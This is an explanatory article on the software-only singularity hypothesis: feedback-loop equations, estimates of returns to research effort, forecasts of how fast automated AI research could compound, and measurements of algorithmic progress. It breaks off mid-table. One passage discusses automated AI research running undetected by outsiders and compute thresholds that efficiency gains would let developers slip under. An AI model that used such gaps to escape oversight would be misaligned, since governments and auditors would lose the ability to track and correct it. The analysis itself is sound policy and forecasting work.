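# The software-only singularity hypothesis and the role of hardware costs in AI progress

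## What the software-only singularity hypothesis claims

The software-only singularity hypothesis holds that once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could accelerate, and keep accelerating, through better software alone, even if the stock of computer chips never grows. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of quotations listed with their dates, finds the name in a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Many other writers call the same scenario a software intelligence explosion.

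### The inputs to AI progress

A company needs computing power (compute), data, algorithms and researchers to build a better AI system. Companies use compute in three ways. Training compute runs an algorithm that builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using huge amounts of data. Experimental compute tests research ideas before a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models, whether to answer customers or to write code for the company's own researchers. A company can move chips between these uses, training a model on them one month and running copies of it the next.

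Almost everything else that improves AI counts as software in this debate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), the main statement of the hypothesis, includes the structure of the model, the training algorithm and techniques for obtaining good data. It also includes "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it, for example, use a web browser or work in a chain with other models.

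Some software progress improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms made it 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026 to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

A developer can use such a gain to get the same model at a lower cost or a more capable model at the old cost. OpenAI mostly cut costs when it went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly increased capability when it went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Inference efficiency is separate, and determines how many copies of a model fit on a given set of chips.

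### Once round the loop

The hypothesis claims that if AI systems could replace any researcher or engineer at an AI company who could do the job remotely, software progress would accelerate even if the stock of chips stayed fixed from then on. Each improvement in software would speed up the search for the next one by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. Assuming a fixed stock of chips isolates the effect of software. Eth and Davidson expect companies to keep adding hardware, which would make acceleration more likely.

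Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a workforce this could give OpenAI. The company has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and models produce roughly half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

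That estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as current systems, and early versions may need far more. Eth and Davidson consider automated researchers that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

The copies then do research by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and keeping what works. Some of their findings reduce the computing power needed to run a model, so more copies fit on the same chips. Others make training more efficient, so the next model is more capable with the same amount of training compute. The company puts the improved model to work on research, and the second round starts with more copies or more capable ones, even though the company has bought no new chips.

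Whether the second round of improvement goes faster than the first depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work.

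If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. The doublings would all last equally long if each took exactly twice as many papers as the one before. Researchers express this relationship as the returns to research effort, or *r*, and a fully automated loop accelerates when *r* is above 1. This simplified example ignores compute for experiments and assumes that the researchers grow in number but not in ability.

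### From Good to Eth and Davidson

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument does not distinguish between better chips and better programs. Some of the first people to put it into equations focused on chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the long-run growth in what a chip can do.

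Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. He imagined a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite its own design, improving mainly through changes to its software. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a capable process applied to itself should either flatline or explode, and would almost never advance at a human pace. The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, and their debate, which also involved colleagues, eventually became a book.

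Both outcomes in that post depend on a quantity that nobody had measured. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He asked each side of the argument to write down its curve for these returns, so that the curves could be tested against historical evidence.

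Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a quantitative model that treats better software as a multiplier on compute. If one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a developer's "effective compute" is ten times its physical compute. In the model, AI automation speeds up software research, chip research and the wider economy together, and spending on training also rises. In the median simulation, AI took about three years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them.

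Davidson's 2023 result leaves open how much of the acceleration comes from software. In a 2025 report, Davidson and Eth addressed this question by holding hardware constant. They judged a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates the research and society does not intervene, but added that nobody could be confident either way. In 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, presented the same software feedback loop to governments as something to prepare for.

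### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

The main terms in this debate have no settled meanings. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found people using "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback, for AI that improves itself with full autonomy, and for growth faster than exponential. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Researchers who expect the same course of AI progress can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

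The claim that AI helps improve AI is modest and old. Programming assistants already speed up the people who write training code, and language models produce training data for other language models. This feedback doesn't have to eliminate human work. Better chips have long run better chip-design software, yet chip companies still employ engineers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes this point against current enthusiasm. It argues that models have improved quickly at coding because a machine can check the answers, which doesn't mean they are gaining the other abilities that research demands, such as noticing that an approach has failed and starting again.

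Full automation would remove people from the research. Cunningham and colleagues explain why Good was wrong to think that an explosion would unquestionably follow. The fizzling example involves no humans, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. A shortage of data or experimental compute could slow the loop in the same way.

Acceleration does not strictly require full automation either. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Under that definition, a constant number of people could still be working.

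The software-only singularity hypothesis claims that acceleration would be self-sustaining, but such acceleration need not last. Suppose AI is especially good at improving kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, perfecting them could only double their efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also got better at something with more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect growth spurts because AI will almost certainly help with some parts of model training more than others.

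Ord shows that accelerating growth does not necessarily reach infinity in finite time, which is a further claim. In the accelerating version of the paper-writing example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings fits into eight months. If the *n*th doubling instead takes 12/*n* months (12, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), each is still shorter than the last, but their sum has no upper bound, so capability remains finite on every date. This growth is still faster than any exponential.

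Ord adds that however large the gain from each trip round the loop, no infinity arises unless the time per trip shrinks rapidly towards zero. That condition is very hard to meet when the process includes training runs, which can last three months or more. An infinity is impossible in the real world, because some problems can't be solved until others have been and hardware has a maximum speed. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. The "singularity" in the hypothesis's name marks the point where a simple model stops describing reality, and the growth before that point could still be enormous.

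### Why it matters whether the loop needs new chips

A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while a better chip requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years. If acceleration depended on new hardware, governments, rival companies and safety researchers would have some time to react during each round of improvement, but they might have very little if it came from software alone.

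A software-only singularity would also be hard to detect. New factories and data centres are large and draw a lot of power, whereas a software loop can run in existing buildings, on models the developer uses internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders knowing, and they want companies to report on it to governments and independent auditors.

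The rules policymakers are considering mostly work through hardware. Some proposals would have governments track where chips go, while others would require safety tests for any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Fast software progress makes such a threshold less effective. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer can use a tenth of the compute to build a model the rule was meant to cover, and stay below the threshold.

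A freeze on new chips would also slow AI progress less than one might expect. Eth and Davidson estimate that once AI can do all AI research, even a feedback loop that fizzles out could produce a year or so of gains at roughly the overall pace of 2025, without new hardware. Controlling chips would still have some effect, because the loop has to run on existing ones. Chan and colleagues therefore propose closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated research, including ways to pause particular workloads.

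The practical importance of the hypothesis depends on three questions. The first is whether software gains compound on a fixed stock of chips, given the compute, data and time that research requires. The second is how quickly and cheaply those gains spread from the developer that finds them to everyone else. The third is what limits embodied systems, which are AI systems that act through physical machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Even with better software, someone must still build the machine, collect the data and test the result in the world.

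## The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

Most models of a software-only singularity borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. Chan and colleagues write it for AI software as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

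Here *A* is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra research effort speeds up software progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

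The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate those researchers can achieve.

Full automation makes *E* depend on *A*, because better software enlarges the automated workforce. If *A* measures inference efficiency, *E* is proportional to *A*. If *A* measures training efficiency, *E* is proportional to *A* only if research ability rises in proportion to efficiency, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

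When *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β, so growth accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* before any automation happens. If human research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, E^λ / A^β must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. This makes *r*, or λ/β, equal to the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. There is some historical evidence about both rates.

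### One loop that accelerates and one that fizzles

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They calculated each value by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after roughly 8.5 doublings, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

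The same calculation reaches infinity at around 19 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. The example is cautious in one respect, though, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed that a sudden increase in the number of researchers would bring.

If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.81, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The first doubling again takes 4.5 months, and the next three take 5.2, 6 and 6.8 months. After 17 months, software quality has improved about ninefold, compared with roughly 500-fold in the accelerating case. Nine doublings take more than six years, by which time progress has slowed to less than a third of its original pace.

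Software can improve quickly for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson describe a case where *r* is 0.7 and full automation has already shortened the first doubling to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on *r*, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, a more usual value, the gap shrinks to about 0.17, and growth takes about 37 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. Reaching that rate also takes 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, and software might reach its limits before then.

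A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic. The data are too thin to estimate the two exponents reliably on their own, but Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is more reliable. The 17-month figure is therefore best taken as an illustration of how compounding works.

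### Estimates of *r*

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the methods behind most of the estimates. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. When data are scarce, they recommend starting with a broad range of plausible values for the exponents, allowing for random variation in progress, and using the data to narrow the range.

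Their clearest case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Chess programs have numerical ratings, so the researchers could work out how much less computing each version released between 2013 and 2024 needed to play as well as an earlier one. For most AI fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. The central estimate of returns to research effort in chess is 0.8, which would mean that progress slows over time instead of accelerating.

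The estimates for most other fields are above 1. The table combines Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models with figures that Eth and Davidson collected from Epoch AI's research.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best option under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
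| Language models | 1.9 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 3.5 |

The ranges around these numbers are wide. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentiles run from 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for three fields, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below and above it.

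Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They gave compute a weight of two thirds and labour one third, based on how companies divide their research budgets. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the weighted growth rate of the inputs gives an *r* of about 0.96.

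That figure applies to a company whose staff and compute both keep growing. In a software-only singularity only the labour grows, so Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by labour's share of one third. All their estimates then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. Researchers disagree about how much a fixed stock of chips would hold back research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its model.

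Eth and Davidson instead adjust the historical figures by judgement. They first raise the figures to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out some kinds of software progress, and then lower them to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware would stay fixed. This final range also includes the threshold.

### Errors in both directions

Growth in compute probably makes the estimates too high. While researchers were improving AI software, their companies were also buying far more chips. The extra chips allowed more experiments and made some ideas useful that would have achieved little at a small scale. An estimate that credits all the software progress to researchers overstates what they could do with a fixed stock of chips.

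Leaving out post-training lowers estimates of *r*. Most estimates cover only the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They miss gains from later training and better scaffolding, and Eth and Davidson think including these could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.

Counting papers to measure research effort can bias the estimate of *r* in either direction. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. That idea drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. The estimate is too low if the omitted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and too high if it grew faster. Ho and Whitfill suspect that their OpenAI figure is too low for this reason, since universities also contribute ideas, and university staff and compute have probably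 grown more slowly than a leading company's.

Any useful measure of research effort should explain progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0), but Erdil and colleagues often find no measure that does. The available records are too crude to show how much research achieves, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

It is also unclear what a doubling of software quality means. The estimates mostly track training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends on inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Gains in model capability are even harder to quantify. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, the equation understates the value of these gains. But if *A* is meant to measure intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

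### The case for even odds

One argument for putting the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50% uses rough figures for language-model companies. It assumes that each year algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, research compute grows fourfold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after a discount for duplicated work. It also assumes that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour.

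With these weights, *r* is 1.5 when all inputs grow together. If compute stops growing, only labour's 0.6 share counts, and *r* falls to 0.9. If algorithms had improved fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, *r* with fixed compute would be 0.99.

The last step is to convert training efficiency into research labour. Doubling efficiency lets a company train a better model, which may be worth more than running twice as many copies of the old one. If each doubling of efficiency is worth 1.1 doublings of labour, the estimate of 0.9 rises to 0.99. If it is worth two, the estimate rises to 1.8 and the loop accelerates strongly. Someone unsure of these inputs could reasonably put the odds of acceleration near even, because plausible changes to any of them move the result across the threshold.

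Sceptics reply that past progress came from scaling up chips, spending, staff and algorithms together. Algorithms have always improved faster than companies could build hardware, so the historical trend already includes this difference in speed. The difference is therefore no reason to expect algorithms to pull ahead once AI does the research.

The calculation removes compute's share to meet this objection, but the size of that share has to be assumed. Labour and compute rose in the same years, so the records do little to separate their effects. If compute is given Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds instead of 0.4, the result falls far below 1. The sceptics also lack evidence on how far researchers would change their methods to need less compute if research labour grew a thousandfold without more chips, because no company has ever been in that position.

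Forethought's research on algorithms that work better at larger scales strengthens the sceptical case, since it implies software would have improved more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that such algorithms could also raise the odds of an explosion. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, a company that automates its research with far more chips than today may find gains that past researchers could not have discovered, and past progress would be a poor guide in either direction.

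Ho and Whitfill think better statistical analysis of the existing data won't settle the matter. They propose experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### How much research can happen at once

The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, a problem that even a perfect estimate of *r* would not fix. With λ at 1, a thousandfold increase in researchers immediately makes progress a thousand times as fast, and an infinite number would finish any amount of research instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run.

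The economist Philip Trammell has worked on this problem, most recently in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Ho and Whitfill attribute to him an alternative equation in which the effect of research effort depends on how good the software already is, and neither research effort nor software quality can make up for a shortage of the other.

In the expression 1 / (1/A + 1/R), where *A* is the level of the software and *R* is research effort, the result can't exceed *A*, however large *R* becomes. If *A* is 1, raising *R* from 1 to 10 increases the result from 0.5 to 0.91, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds only another 0.09. At that point, more researchers barely help until the software improves and raises the ceiling. The feedback loop can still run, and whether it accelerates depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

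Trammell's approach weakens predictions of a sudden leap on the day automation is complete. It has less bearing on the following years, partly because the new equation is even harder to fit to data. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's 2026 paper when they warn that the usual models may fail for very large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested those models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

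### How fast and how far the loop could run

The most detailed forecast based on these quantities is a simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Compute stays fixed from then on.

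Davidson and Houlden estimate that this increase would initially make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. One source was a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a tenfold speed-up. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs, their combined estimates implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up, with a factor of 5.5 from faster thinking and 2.8 from greater numbers, because adding workers leads to more duplicated work than making them think faster. They set their final estimates lower because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

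For *r* after the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reach the median in steps, which show how much depends on judgement:

- They start from 1.4, the estimate for computer vision.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training run.
- They lower it to about 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
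- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that need ever more hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2 because the easier discoveries will be gone by around 2030.

The doubling in the second step is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final median to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5, so this uncertain conversion can determine whether the typical simulated loop accelerates.

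Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on software quality and reduce *r* by a constant amount with every doubling, so that *r* reaches 0 at the ceiling. They run the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges. To convert the results into overall AI progress, they assume that software and growing compute have each supplied half of recent progress. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

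| AI progress at recent rates | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, came three years after ChatGPT. If the same amount of progress happened in a single year, it would start from systems that already match human experts at AI research. Six years of progress at the earlier pace is roughly a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this increase might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

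A typical run in these results is fast mainly because of the initial jump to 900 times as much labour. At the median values, each early doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so progress barely accelerates, and *r* falls below 1 when software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The 60% figure is therefore not the probability of a long, self-sustaining acceleration. The more extreme outcomes do need a strong feedback loop, and ten years of progress in one year requires both a high *r* and a distant ceiling.

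Two changes to the simulation barely affect the chance of compressing three years of AI progress into one. The chance is 57% with time allowed to retrain each new model, and 59% with a gradual build-up to full automation. The gradual version raises the chance of compressing ten years into one from about 18% to 32%, but it also uses more optimistic values for *r* and the ceiling.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. By contrast, the median scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulated outcomes. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting its specific numbers.

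### The distance to the limits of software

No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert, so software improvement must have a limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* applies the same reasoning to chips and chip production. The software limit determines how long an accelerating loop could last, and Davidson and Houlden consider its position the least certain part of their model.

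Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point for training efficiency. By one estimate, everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train. Training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning, an improvement of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

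They then ask how far human learning falls short of the best possible, and multiply together guesses about seven kinds of improvement:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
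| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated AI researcher. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching the limit would take 6 to 16 years at that rate.

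The largest guess in the table rests on Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers derived from language models in 2022. Under this rule, a model uses its training compute best when it learns from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By this rule, the brain is much too large for the data it takes in, and a smaller brain with far more experience could perform as well after 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

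James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), he and Davidson discuss the ideal brain that the estimate implies, which would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. There is good reason for doubt, because the rule describes how one family of artificial networks learns to predict text, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain's design might follow a completely different rule.

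Removing this item shrinks the estimated distance between human learning and the limit by one order of magnitude at the low end and by five at the high end (before the reduction for overlap). Several orders of magnitude would still remain, enough for a few years of progress at recent rates. But a nearer limit would make *r* fall faster with each doubling, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one depends heavily on the limit being more than ten orders of magnitude away.

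## How fast AI software improves, and how much of it depends on scale

Any estimate of *r* depends on how fast software improves. Researchers measure this by tracking how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company matches last year's model with a third of the compute, its training software has become three times as efficient, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of three.

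### From 3 to 20 times a year

Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Most later estimates are higher. Anson Ho (2026) collects several in Epoch AI's newsletter, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one by Aaron Scher, and one that Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025. Ho also offers a personal guess for the whole of training.

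| Estimate | Stage of training | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

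Pretraining is the first stage of training, and post-training is everything after it, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems.

Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and fit a trend to the decline in their training compute. Few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores, so one unusual pair of models can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that rate would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

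Others fit a single equation to many models, linking performance to compute and release date. This uses the data better but requires stronger assumptions. One of Ho's equations, for example, assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Results also vary by method within a single study. The 2025 figure of 6 rises to 10 when Ho and colleagues compare models directly, and to 20 when they use an ordinary regression.

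The estimates also cover different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training. The later ones rely on benchmark scores, so they include some of its benefits, but companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure its efficiency properly. The gains from post-training may be large. On science and mathematics benchmarks, the improvement from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. These models also need far more compute to run, so a company could run fewer of them on the same chips.

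AI software becomes several times more efficient each year, and the public evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the debate. Their 700-fold figure for matching GPT-2 implies improvement by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is near the bottom of the table, and it describes training at the small scale of 2019.

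### Which improvements produced the gains

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a factor of a million between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. One possible explanation is that a few improvements became much more valuable as companies trained larger models. Such improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they cut the required compute by a larger factor in larger training runs.

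Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab looked for algorithmic improvements in published work and tested a few on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full model's size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain on the small model, though developers later adopted it widely for large ones. The team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scales.

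Josephson concludes that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. The tests can't support that figure, because the team used only one size of model and relied on the literature to judge what happens at other sizes. FlashAttention, one of the three improvements, saves time without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, so studies that measure compute by operations would not count it as a gain.

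Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a more direct test to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the parts of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, or error in predicting text.

They tested five kinds of component:

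- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- the method for keeping track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the schedule for how large a step the model takes at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters

No single component produced as much as a twofold gain, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 7.9 times when they tested everything together.

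The researchers then added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each piece of text, contribute a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Together with the improvements they had tested, these multiply to a factor of 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

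### How a gain can grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. LSTMs process text one token at a time, while transformers can process a whole passage at once during training. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

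The effect follows from how loss falls as compute *C* increases. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

For example, if *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, the exponent is 0.25, and each 10,000-fold increase in training compute makes the gain ten times as large. If *a* and *b* are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with their modern transformer and a "retro" version built from older components improving with compute at almost the same rate.

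Another scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too little of a growing compute budget into data. The Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022, and the benefit of the correction grows with the budget.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

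| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
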